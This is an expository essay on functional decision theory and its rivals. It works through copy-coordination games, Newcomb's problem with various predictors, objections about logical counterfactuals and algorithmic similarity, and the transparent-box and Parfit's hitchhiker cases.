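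Wei Dai corrected his own theory in 2010 because of a smaller problem of this kind. Two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. In his original theory, an agent chose the best output for the input she received, based on what that output implied about the other copy. If choosing A on seeing "1" implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, and both options look worthless. If choosing A instead implies that the other copy chooses B, and choosing B implies that the other copy chooses A, both options look equally good, and copy 1 breaks the tie by choosing A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

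Dai had assumed that the best overall strategy would result if each copy chose her own best act, as he explains in a passage quoted in the discussion of *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series about turning his theory into an algorithm. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out the two versions formally. In the corrected version, the agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before considering any input. She chooses the best mapping, f*, and returns f*(X) when she receives an input X. With two copies and two options there are four mappings, and each of the two mappings that assign the copies different options earns $10.

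Soares and Fallenstein defend choosing policies because a policy can always imitate an agent who conditions on her observations, while such an agent cannot always imitate the best policy. This is a good argument against CDT, but it doesn't explain the fault in Dai's original theory, which already didn't condition on observations and went wrong because each copy chose for one input at a time.

*UDT1.01* explains the fault by treating the versions of an agent who see different things as players in a single game, all with the same goals. Such players can still get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve by changing only her own. If the ten voters wore numbered badges and each chose only for her own number, "nobody votes" would be an equilibrium, because one extra vote would cost $1,000 and win nothing. An agent choosing a policy compares "nobody votes" with "everybody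 votes" and picks the second.

Someone who prefers to choose acts could reply that the badges are irrelevant, so an agent should expect a copy with a different badge to do as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen sessions. A CDT agent skips today, because going today won't make her go next week. An FDT agent goes, because she sees no relevant difference between today's decision and next week's.

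Ignoring the date works at the gym, and ignoring the badges works in the voting game, but agents who ignore their numbers in the volunteer's game again either all volunteer or all refuse. An agent who chooses acts must therefore decide in advance which observations to ignore. Choosing policies avoids this, because the agent can compare plans that use the number with plans that don't.

Searching over policies takes much longer than searching over acts. With a thousand numbers and two acts, there are 2^1000 policies, a 302-digit number. In this game she only has to count volunteers, because the numbers are otherwise interchangeable, but most problems have no such shortcut. An agent who makes ten yes-or-no observations in a row, with two acts available each time, has even more policies to compare. *UDT1.01* concludes that nobody could run the theory in this form without restricting the kinds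 of environment it has to handle.

### Which of the thousand volunteers

A thousand policies tie for best, one for each possible volunteer. FDT as published has no rule for choosing between them. loops argues that the agents will coordinate anyway, because they all run the same deterministic process and so break the tie in the same way, perhaps by taking the lowest number. In that case, number 1 volunteers and the other 999 collect their million.

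This works only if the agents break the tie before they look at their numbers, as loops assumes. Suppose each agent instead looked at its number and then chose the first policy on the list that made another agent volunteer. Number 1 would choose the policy where number 2 volunteers, everyone else would choose the one where number 1 volunteers, and nobody would volunteer.

In a comment on loops's post, Gurkenglas doubts that a good decision theory needs to pick one of several equally good options, when it could have the agent toss a coin. FDT relies on agents doing things for reasons, and there is no reason to prefer number 1 to number 2. But in this game, tossing a coin lowers the average payoff. If each agent separately picked one of the thousand policies at random, there would be a 37% chance that nobody volunteered, and the average payoff would fall to about $631,000. Even with the best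 coin, which comes up "volunteer" 0.69% of the time, the agents would do worse on average than if they all followed the same arbitrary rule.

Two agents can therefore both follow FDT and still not be copies in the way this game requires. Suppose half the agents, chosen at random, break ties in favour of the lowest number and the other half in favour of the highest. There is about a one in four chance that agent 1 and agent 1,000 will each wait for the other to volunteer. The same two groups would have no trouble in the voting game, which has a single best policy, so how alike two agents must be depends on the problem they face.

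An agent who isn't sure that the others share her function can reduce the risk that nobody volunteers by choosing a policy with more volunteers. Each extra volunteer costs her only about $1,000 on average. Suppose she thinks each of the others has an independent 90% chance of running her function, including its tie-breaking rule, and that the rest never volunteer. A policy with one volunteer is then worth about $899,000 to her, one with two about $988,000, and one with three about $996,000. A fourth volunteer would lower the figure slightly, so she should choose three.

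The remaining objection is that if ties go to the lowest number, the volunteer is number 1, who pays $1 knowing that she will get nothing back. loops accepts that FDT ignores fairness between the agents and counts only the total over all the numbers one might have had. Anyone who didn't yet know her number would want all thousand agents to follow FDT. But a selfish agent who already knows that she is number 1, and who has not yet adopted FDT, has no reason to adopt it now. Soares conceded something similar about CDT agents in problems that have already begun.

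Number 1 volunteers only because her starting beliefs, P, leave open which number she has. If each agent's P already included her number, the agents would be applying the same rule to different starting beliefs. Each would choose a policy that has somebody else volunteer, so nobody would volunteer.

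## A predictor whose model of you may not be a copy

In the volunteer's game, the rules guarantee that the agents are copies of one another. In Newcomb's problem, all you know about the predictor is that she has been right 99% of the time, so you have to work out whether any part of her method computes what you compute.

Suppose she has an accurate model of your decision function. Then, as before, you expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. To see how these figures depend on her method, write the difference like this:

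> U(one box) − U(two boxes) = d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Here d is the probability that box B is full when you imagine taking one box, minus the probability that it is full when you imagine taking both. With the accurate model, d is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and one-boxing is $979,000 better in expectation.

All three theories can use this formula, but they differ on how to set d. A CDT agent always sets it to zero. An EDT agent estimates it from the predictor's track record and gets 0.98, however the predictor works. (She can't do this if she is already certain that she will take both boxes, because she then can't suppose that she has learned otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Spohn, point out that extreme starting beliefs of this kind can make an EDT agent do anything.) An FDT agent needs to know how the predictor makes its accurate predictions before she can set d.

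### Brain scans, genes and teachers

The easiest method to classify is simulation. The predictor scans your brain and runs the scan on a computer until the simulated person reaches for a box. The computer does the same reasoning as you, apart from a 1% error rate, so d is 0.98. (Whether you could tell that you were not the simulated person is a separate problem, which a later case takes up.)

The predictor may also do without a scan. If she knows that you follow FDT, she can work out what it recommends in Newcomb's problem with pencil and paper. She doesn't decide as you do, and may think you foolish for leaving $1,000 behind. But Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an accurate mental representation of your decision function is enough to give you, in effect, a "twin" inside her mind. She could even ask a colleague who worked out the answer last year. Her prediction would then depend on the function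 in the way that a scribe's note of a calculator's output depends on the calculator.

Suppose she predicts from a cheek swab. In the past, 99% of people with a certain gene took one box and 99% of people without it took both, so she fills box B for carriers. Suppose the gene works by giving people a liking for sealed boxes, which most of them act on without much thought. You notice the liking in yourself but decide by FDT anyway. As with the predictor who looks only at eye colour, your reasoning doesn't affect her prediction, so d is zero and you should take both boxes. If you are a carrier, her prediction is wrong and you leave with $1,001,000.

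But a method that uses the same swab can contain a copy. Suppose the gene gives people a talent for abstract reasoning, and nearly all carriers end up following FDT. The predictor fills carriers' boxes because she has seen many FDT agents face this problem and take one box. If FDT had recommended two boxes, those agents would have taken two, and she would now leave carriers' boxes empty. Her prediction therefore depends on the output of your function, even though she has only a swab from you, so you should take one box.

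The same applies when a predictor relies on who taught you. Your teacher may have drilled her students to take one box as a matter of manners, and you may have dropped the habit since. A predictor who relies on that habit has no copy of you. But if your teacher taught you FDT, and the predictor relies on what FDT agents do, then the predictor does have a copy of you.

In practice you would seldom know which of these accounts is true. Let c be your probability that the prediction runs through your decision function, with 99% accuracy when it does. Then d is 0.98 × c, and one-boxing is better whenever c is above about 0.1%. If you think there is a 99% chance that the predictor relies on a taste for sealed boxes and a 1% chance that she modelled your reasoning, one-boxing is still $8,800 better in expectation. You weighted the possibilities in the same way when you cooperated with a possible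 twin. An FDT agent should take both boxes on the grounds that the prediction is based only on genetics if it is at least 99.9% sure of that, but not otherwise.

### Why the lesion is different

The smoking lesion has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, but an FDT agent can be sure of the mechanism because it is part of the story. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then 50% whichever output she imagines. Smoking is worth $501,000 to her and refraining is worth $500,000, so she smokes.

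Yudkowsky, in *Toxoplasmosis dilemma*, gives a more everyday case. From about 2011, some researchers thought that infection with a parasite carried by cats made people fonder of cats, though later studies may not have supported this. If it were true, wanting to stroke a kitten would be a sign that you were infected. But if the kitten in front of you is healthy, an FDT agent strokes it, because holding back wouldn't cure an infection.

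Defenders of EDT answer the lesion problem with what philosophers call the tickle defence. An agent who notices her craving for a cigarette already has evidence of the lesion, so smoking tells her nothing more, and she may as well smoke. The same reasoning leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a problem for anyone who wants to one-box. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and also smoke, since in both cases the larger benefit depends on something she cannot affect.

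Yudkowsky and Soares reply by imagining a CDT agent who can bind herself in advance. Before the predictor makes a prediction, she would pay up to $979,000 to be unable to take the second box. She would pay nothing to be unable to smoke, because binding herself has no effect on the lesion. So even by her own standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters for decisions.

This test is useful for predictors, but it misses some copies. Binding yourself to cooperate before a brain scan changes the scan, but it has no effect on a twin on the far side of the universe. A CDT agent would therefore turn down an offer to bind herself to cooperate with that twin, even though FDT recommends cooperating. Only a predictor who examines you or otherwise learns about you can pass the test.

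Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce accept that one-boxers get rich, but answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Schwarz says much the same of the version with two transparent boxes, where he thinks most people who choose rationally leave with $1,000. One can build a problem to reward any rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who pays only its followers. They think Newcomb's predictor is fairer, because she pays according to the act she predicts, regardless of how anyone arrives at it. This is a good reply to the charge that the problem is rigged, but it doesn't answer the causal decision theorist's main point that the contents of the boxes are already fixed when you choose.

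### Two calculators and a minus sign

MIRI sums up FDT as choosing the output with "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there are facts about what counts as an instance.

In one of MacAskill's arguments, a physical process, like the gene, makes people one-box and also leads to money in the box. Nobody predicts anything, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. If a person instead looks at the process and fills the box based on what she sees, MacAskill expects FDT to switch to one-boxing, and he asks why it should matter that the influence passes through a person. He then imagines a series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more like a predictor. FDT's advice must flip somewhere along the series, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that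 difference.

Part of this objection rests on a misreading. As the taste for sealed boxes showed, adding a person makes no difference by itself. The person's prediction has to rely on something that depends on your decision function. FDT's recommendation does still flip somewhere along the series, but an FDT agent can say more about this than MacAskill allows. As the agent moves along the series, her probability that the process contains a copy rises, and one-boxing gradually becomes more attractive. At the point where her choice changes, the two options are worth the same to her, so the exact location of that point doesn't matter. But this reply works only if there is a fact about whether the process contains a copy, and MacAskill's calculator example is meant to show that there isn't.

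MacAskill imagines two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign land, is identical except that it prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none and omits it wherever ours prints one. Asked for 6288 + 1048, ours displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that which algorithm a calculator is running depends only on how people interpret the symbols. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation of you, so under functional decision theory, whether you should take one box would depend on how people interpret the simulation's output.

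In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers replied to a similar argument by Hilary Putnam, who had claimed that, on a suitable reading of its states, an ordinary rock runs every program. Chalmers said that a physical system carries out a computation only if its states can be paired with the computation's steps so that each state would lead to the correct next one, even for inputs the system never receives. A rock fails this test because, given a different input, it would not have gone on to the matching state. Both of MacAskill's calculators pass it for addition, if you relabel the foreign one's display. On Chalmers's account, one system can carry out several computations at once, so the foreign calculator may both add and add-and-reverse.

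The labels matter even less for FDT. If you learn that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, you know what both calculators will display. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's behaviour determines how to read her screen. Suppose her simulation prints a minus sign when the simulated you takes one box. If she knows this and fills box B when she sees it, d is 0.98 and you should take one box. If she misreads the sign and fills the box for two-boxers, d is −0.98 and taking both boxes is $981,000 better. In both cases the contents of the box depend on your decision function. You can work out what to do without deciding whether the simulation runs "the same" algorithm as you or its reverse, since the names we give to algorithms are partly conventional.

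A harder question is how much of you the predictor's model has to match. Soares distinguishes having your whole mind in two places from sharing one small decision rule. If your whole mind were running in two bodies ten light years apart, anything you did in one you would also do in the other, even a silly dance or a doodle. Such duplicates are rare, but Newcomb's predictor, like a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, only has to match you on one limited problem.

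This makes copies easier to find, but perhaps too easy. A choice between one box and two has only two possible results, so very different systems can produce the same one. A machine that prints "one box" for everybody matches your output if you take one box, but no FDT agent should count it as a copy. Chalmers's condition rules it out if you compare the two over a range of inputs, since the machine prints "one box" even where taking both is plainly better. But two real reasoners also give different outputs for some inputs. You can use Chalmers's account to check whether a system carries out a computation you have already specified, but not to decide how wide a range of inputs should count or how many of the intermediate steps must agree. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge this gap in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they write that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of "algorithmic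 similarity".

The machine doesn't qualify as a copy because it would still have printed "one box" if your function had returned "two boxes". This explanation relies on a counterfactual in which your function returns something it doesn't actually return, and FDT also needs an account of such counterfactuals.

### If the sum had come out differently

If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the calculators in Paris and Tokyo would presumably both display 7337. But the sum is actually 7336, so 7336 and 7337 would be the same number, and subtracting 7336 from each would give 0 = 1. Anyone who uses the supposition therefore has to accept what it implies about the displays but stop drawing consequences somewhere before arithmetic becomes inconsistent.

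An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem has the same trouble when she imagines her function returning "two boxes". The function returns whichever option has the higher expected value, and $990,000 for one-boxing is more than $11,000 for two-boxing, so she seems to have to imagine that $11,000 is the larger number. FDT's formula doesn't require this, because she changes only what her graph shows as depending on the function's output. The result therefore depends on how the graph was drawn. Someone must already have drawn an arrow from her function to the predictor's program, which may give the same outputs but look completely different because it is written in another programming language with every step rearranged.

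Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no general method for drawing these arrows and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians, they point out, reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either that supposition or its opposite is presumably a contradiction. FDT also needs only a narrow range of impossible suppositions, mostly about how a prediction would differ if the function had a different output, and people manage those fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

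The mathematical example is weaker than it looks, because nobody knew whether the twin prime conjecture was true when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, so it might really have been false. An FDT agent who has finished her calculation knows that her function returns "one box", so to consider what would follow if it returned "two boxes", she has to suppose something she knows is false. Computability theory offers a better precedent. People in that field routinely say that if one unsolvable problem had a solution, another would too. They know that neither does, yet they agree on which of these statements are true. But they have exact rules for reducing one problem to another, and FDT doesn't yet have comparable rules.

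It would be convenient to do without special suppositions and use the ordinary "if" of logic. A commenter on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explains why that fails. Take an agent who knows her own source code and has proved that doing nothing pays $0. She will do nothing if she can also prove that acting leads to a loss. Let G be the sentence "If the agent can prove G, then acting leads to a loss". (Logicians know how to build sentences that refer to themselves in this way.) The agent can now reason as follows:

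1. Suppose I can prove G. I know my own code, so I can also prove that I can prove G.
2. Putting the two together, I can prove that acting leads to a loss, so I do nothing.
3. Since I don't act, "if I act, I lose" is true in ordinary logic, where a conditional with a false "if" part always counts as true.
4. So if I can prove G, then acting leads to a loss. That is G, and I have just proved it.

She therefore does nothing, even if acting would have paid her a million dollars, because the argument doesn't depend on the payoff. A common fix is to have her do the opposite of anything she proves she will do, but the commenter adds that this fails on other puzzles.

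*Operationalizing FDT* tries to derive the arrows from an agent's ignorance. Statisticians can often infer what causes what by checking which variables still help predict each other once certain others are known. An agent can do the same with mathematics she hasn't yet worked out, by asking whether learning that one program outputs "one box" would change her estimate of what another outputs. If she already knows the answers, she must first "forget" them or return to an earlier state of mind, and the post offers several ways to do this without settling on one. One step still relies on intuition, which its author says a proper formalization would have to eliminate. The post also leaves the smoking lesion unresolved, which is awkward because the arrows were meant to tell predictors from lesions.

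### The function you happen to use

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents never need to suppose anything impossible. He is a causal decision theorist, but he accepts FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

The question "What would happen if your decision function returned 'two boxes'?" can be read in two ways, according to Kocurek. It can be about the particular function you use, or about whichever function you use. Eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets, which is eight, could have been, because there could have been nine planets. Similarly, the particular function you use could not have returned anything else for these inputs, but you could have used a different function that did. The second reading therefore supposes nothing impossible. If you had used a function that returns "two boxes", the predictor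 would very likely have noticed and left box B empty. Kocurek finds that this reading gives FDT's usual answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the case of Death's appointment book. He also thinks it suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function they use.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They concluded that this does not help, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually has, and the agent would still need to imagine that model behaving differently. Kocurek's version avoids this problem when the predictor learned about you by examining you, since the predictor would have examined a different you. It does not obviously help with twins. If you had used another function, a twin at the far end of the universe would presumably still be using the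 old one, and you would be back to holding her choice fixed, as CDT does. You could instead suppose that the function you and your twin share, whichever it is, had returned "defect", but you would need a reason to imagine both of you changing together, which the arrows were meant to provide.

Kocurek accepts that some agents do face the impossible supposition, namely those who are certain which function they use and would remain certain whatever it returned. A committed decision theorist might be like this, and so might an artificial agent that can read its own source code, the kind of agent FDT's inventors had in mind.

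Kocurek has to answer a worry of Schwarz's about these agents. If someone supposes that a statement and its negation are both true, she seems to give each a probability of 1, while the laws of probability require the two to add up to 1. Kocurek replies that this confuses the theorist's language, in which "not" always obeys the laws of probability, with the agent's, in which "not" may mean something else inside her impossible supposition. Supposing the impossible then means reinterpreting one's words so that the sentence is true, and asking what else is true on that reading. We can find out about impossible suppositions because we are good at considering what words might have meant.

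This shows that an FDT agent can entertain the supposition without violating the probability calculus, but it leaves her with a vast number of possible readings. On some readings, both her function and the predictor's program return "two boxes", while on others only her function does. Kocurek does not claim to have a complete theory, but he says that context determines which readings are reasonable, and suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which dependencies serve them best.

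### The case that there is nothing to find

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, the LessWrong writer jessicata (2026) is much more critical. The title refers to a fable in which mice vote to hang a bell on the cat, but none can say how. She criticizes only FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares's formula defines it, not Dai's theory or the evidential variants.

She begins with a mathematical theory strong enough to prove every true statement of the form "this program halts on this input" or "this program, given this input, returns this output". Ordinary arithmetic is strong enough, because the steps of a finished run, written out, form a proof. She then defines a "computational logical counterfactual" as a false supposition about whether a program halts on a given input or what it returns, or a supposition that plainly implies such a falsehood.

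An FDT agent who has to imagine her function returning "two boxes", when it returns "one box", needs a supposition of exactly this kind. The theory already proves that the function returns "one box". If she adds that it returns "two boxes", the theory contradicts itself, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. She can then prove that box B is full and also that it is empty. (Supposing that a program halts when it really runs forever can be harmless, because arithmetic cannot always prove that a program never halts. This doesn't help FDT, whose agents have to reach a decision.)

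To get a useful answer, the agent must give up part of the theory, but the theory doesn't specify which part. In an earlier post, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, jessicata made the general point that one can reason about an incoherent world only so far before running into a contradiction. She now concludes that computational logical counterfactuals do not exist, that asking for the correct ones is not a well-posed problem, and that FDT, which needs them, cannot be adequately formalized. For readers who don't accept these conclusions, she argues that the problem must at least be difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and that in any case it is philosophical as well as technical.

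The contradiction is real, but it refutes only an agent who adds the false output to everything she knows and then draws every consequence. Under the FDT formula, she cuts the supposition off from whatever produced the real output, so jessicata's argument depends on the claim that there is no correct place to cut. A causal decision theorist has an easier problem. She too imagines acts that a deterministic agent will not perform, but she can take a physical description of the world, change the position of an arm, and use the laws of physics to calculate what follows. The change breaks a law, but the calculation is still well defined. Arithmetic has no physical state that an FDT agent could change in the same way to suppose a different output.

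Critics also need to explain what an agent should do instead, and the earlier post offered two accounts. According to "counterfactual nonrealism", there are no facts about what would have happened, and an agent chooses by what she can establish will follow if she takes an act. This account has to deal with proofs like the one about G. According to "policy-dependent source code", a robot whose program turns left, and who considers turning right, should imagine that its programmers wrote a different program. That imagined world is consistent, but a commenter objected that it may be very strange. If turning left has always brought higher rewards, the most likely world in which the robot turns right could be one with very different rewards, and the robot might turn right because that imaginary world looks attractive. In reply, jessicata agreed that the proposal resembles EDT in the smoking lesion,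 and she has since become less confident in it.

So a defender of FDT needs a way to draw the arrows without already knowing which answer one wants. The method should identify a copy in a rearranged program but not in a lesion, and give one answer in mixed cases, such as a gene for talented reasoners. Critics have shown that no one has such a method. To show that none is possible, they would also have to rule out the partial methods, including Kocurek's reinterpretations and the agent who "forgets" what she has proved.

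Even if nobody ever finds a general method, much of FDT's advice about simple cases still holds. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) suggests why with a parable. A delivery robot in the asteroid belt guarantees the shortest route but takes an hour, and a customer who has found a 15-minute route sues. The robot argues that an accurate simulation of the whole pizzeria would include the robot's own program, so it could only show the hour-long route. The judge prefers the simulation that every delivery robot uses for planning, which leaves the robot out and takes the launch velocity as an input.

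A planner can model Newcomb's problem by leaving out both her own reasoning and the predictor's. She uses a single input, "one box" or "two boxes", which sets her act and, 99% of the time, the prediction. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and the calculation supposes nothing impossible. But a CDT agent can build a planning model too, with the input connected only to her act, and in that model taking both boxes pays more. You can use the rule "choose as if your copies exist" to connect the input once you have decided that the predictor's model is a copy. Most people who accept FDT will agree on the connection when that model is a scan of your brain, but they may not when the predictor has only a swab and a table of past choices. Without a general method, neither side could then show the other to be wrong.

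## Two full boxes in plain sight

So far the agent has had to choose without knowing what was in box B. Gary Drescher, in his 2006 book *Good and Real*, made both boxes transparent. The agent can see the $1,000 in box A and, if it is there, the $1,000,000 in box B. The predictor is still right 99% of the time. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. Should the agent leave the $1,000?

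The rule has to specify what a person would do on seeing box B full. Someone might take both boxes when B is full and only box B when it is empty. If the rule were "fill the box for one-boxers", the predictor would be wrong about this person whether B was full or empty.

A CDT agent takes both boxes. She conditions on what she sees, so she is certain that box B is full, and she compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one. An EDT agent took one box when B was opaque, because leaving the $1,000 was evidence that B was full. Now that she can see what is in B, her choice gives her no further evidence, and she makes the same comparison as the CDT agent. Neither of them is likely to see a full box B, because the predictor can follow their reasoning and usually leaves it empty. An FDT agent takes only box B, although she is certain that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge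 that most people think she should take both.

### The value of each output

In the FDT agent's graph, her decision function has one output for the input "full" and another for the input "empty". The prediction depends on her output for "full" and determines what is in box B. The contents of box B determine which input she receives, and so which output she acts on. When she sees a full box, she asks what her function should return for "full". Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes if the million were missing.

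Suppose that her function returns "one box" for a full box:

- With probability 0.99, the predictor gets this right and fills box B. The agent takes it and has $1,000,000, which adds $990,000 to the total.
- With probability 0.01, the predictor gets it wrong and leaves box B empty. The agent now acts on her output for "empty". She gets $1,000 if she takes both boxes and nothing otherwise, which adds 0.01q × $1,000.

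Now suppose that it returns "two boxes":

- With probability 0.99, the predictor sees this coming and leaves box B empty. The agent again acts on her output for "empty", which adds 0.99q × $1,000.
- With probability 0.01, the predictor gets it wrong and fills box B. The agent takes both boxes and has $1,001,000, which adds $10,010.

The totals are therefore:

> U(one box) = $990,000 + 0.01q × $1,000
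>
> U(two boxes) = $10,010 + 0.99q × $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares's paper has a misprint in the second total, with "$110,00" in place of $10,010. The right value of q is 1, because what she does when box B is empty affects only whether she gets the $1,000. That makes one-boxing worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. If she wrongly thought that q was 0, one-boxing would still be $979,990 better.

These totals include outcomes that the agent can see have not happened. In most of the scenarios behind the $11,000, box B is empty, but she is looking at a full one. If she discarded those scenarios, she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, as a CDT agent does, and take both boxes. So she takes one box only because she doesn't condition on seeing that box B is full. The general FDT formula has no term for conditioning, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agent doesn't do it. Yet their expression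 for this problem includes "OBS = full", and evaluating it as written gives "two boxes". They leave the term out of their own arithmetic, so including it in the expression was presumably a slip.

An FDT agent doesn't condition on having seen the full box, but she doesn't forget it either. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* discusses an approach that does require her to forget, a requirement its author had always found shaky. The FDT agent has to remember what she saw to know which output to act on, and she would happily bet that the box is full.

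An agent can also learn from the full box and still leave the $1,000. If she already expects to take one box when she sees a full one, she can infer from the full box that the predictor almost certainly predicted her correctly. If she keeps that belief and imagines her function returning "two boxes", she imagines an accurate predictor leaving box B empty, so one-boxing looks better. Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory can reach one-boxing in this way. The drawback is that her choice depends on what she expected of herself. If she had been at least 99% sure that she would take both boxes, she would conclude from the full box that the predictor had made a mistake, and she would take both.

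### A procedure that only the predictor runs

The oddest term in the calculation is 0.99q × $1,000. It belongs to the scenario in which the function returns "two boxes" for a full box, but the agent sees an empty one. She acts on the function's output for an empty box, so her response to a full box exists only in the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares's agent thinks that if her present reasoning concludes "two boxes", the box is probably empty and "my brain does not implement this procedure". So, unlike an agent who may or may not have a twin, she can be sure that someone else has modelled her function, but not that her own body is running it.

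In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by looking only at scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. His example is blackmail, but the transparent boxes are nearly such a case, since scenarios in which nobody takes two full boxes make up 99% of the probability FDT uses to value "two boxes". He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to stop talking about what would happen if the agent performed the act, and to talk only about what would happen if FDT returned it.

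This is good advice, and it makes the calculation easier to understand. A landlord's rule about tenants who keep dogs affects who applies for the flat, even if no tenant ever keeps one. In the same way, the agent's output for "full" can affect what the predictor does even if she never sees a full box. But the landlord writes the rule before anyone applies, whereas the FDT agent is settling her output for "full" after the predictor has responded to it.

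Some defenders go further and say that the agent should doubt whether she is real. A commenter on Schwarz's post passes on such an argument from dxu, a LessWrong user, who holds that a person facing blackmail could be either real or hypothetical, and that her decision determines which. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical.

Schwarz is surely right about this. If an agent sees a full box and takes both boxes, she won't vanish. She will leave with $1,001,000, as one of the few people the predictor got wrong. But FDT's advice doesn't depend on her doubting this. She can take into account scenarios in which her body doesn't run the procedure while knowing that it is running it now.

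### A ride out of the desert

Parfit's hitchhiker is a much older problem with the same structure. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger. He offers her a large reward for taking him home, but can pay only when they get there. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The stranger can tell, so he spends the night in the desert.

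In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, the agent is dying in the desert, and being left there would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT agent who reached the city would keep her money, reasoning in Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that "nothing I do can physically cause me to be back in the desert". An EDT agent would keep it too, because she already knows that she is safe, so learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Both can work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

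| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| The other person predicts | whether the agent will leave $1,000 on seeing a full box | whether the agent will pay $1,000 on reaching the city |
| If she predicts "yes", she | fills box B | gives the agent a ride |
| When choosing, the agent knows that | the million is there | she is safe |
| She can still gain | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The match is exact. Count survival as $1,000,000 and death as zero. An agent who pays on arrival expects 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010. One who doesn't pay expects 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. Both figures are $1,000 lower than the corresponding ones for the boxes with q at 1, so the difference is again $979,010. (There is nothing like q to estimate here, because a hitchhiker who is left in the desert has no choice to make.)

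The driver doesn't need to be nearly that accurate. If she is equally good at spotting people who will pay and people who won't, an FDT agent pays as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. As with Newcomb's predictor, the driver's accuracy must depend on the agent's decision function. It does here, because the agent works out in the desert what she would do in the city, and the agent's face shows the answer. If the driver judged people by something unrelated to that decision, such as their shoes, an FDT agent would not pay the $1,000.

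Parfit says that he couldn't simply decide, in the desert, to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. An FDT agent can promise sincerely, because she expects that she will still think paying is the right choice when she reaches the cash machine.

Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because of how the two problems are described. One description draws attention to money left in a box, and the other to a death in the desert. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that change so easily.

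But the betrayal may be a good reason to treat the two cases differently. If an agent cares more about keeping her word than about $1,000, she will pay the driver even if she follows CDT. She has promised the predictor nothing, so she will take both boxes. Schwarz says if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others, and accept that it would two-box. Soares instead thinks our sense of honour is a rough substitute for FDT's reasoning, and that it gets the right answer in the desert.

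To tell these explanations apart, we need a case with no promise and nobody to betray. The Substack post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives one. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She wakes you if she predicts that you would, and otherwise leaves you asleep. She is right 99.9% of the time, and waking up is very good for you. Thirty years after waking, an FDT agent who values those years of life more than a leg cuts off the leg. The post argues that this is crazy, because by then you are already awake.

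It does sound crazy, and much crazier than paying a driver. Part of the difference must be that the example replaces $1,000 with a leg, but part is probably that nobody is owed the leg. This suggests that we sympathize with paying the driver at least partly because of the debt. If so, the hitchhiker case supports FDT less than it seems to.

### Binding yourself and covering your eyes

Yudkowsky and Soares also have arguments that don't rely on intuitions about deserts. As in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who hears about the transparent boxes early enough will pay to bind herself to leave the $1,000. Here she would pay up to $979,010, and so would an EDT agent. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to predictably behave as though you had bound yourself. An FDT agent acts as she would have bound herself to act, so she doesn't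 need the foresight that binding takes or the money it may cost.

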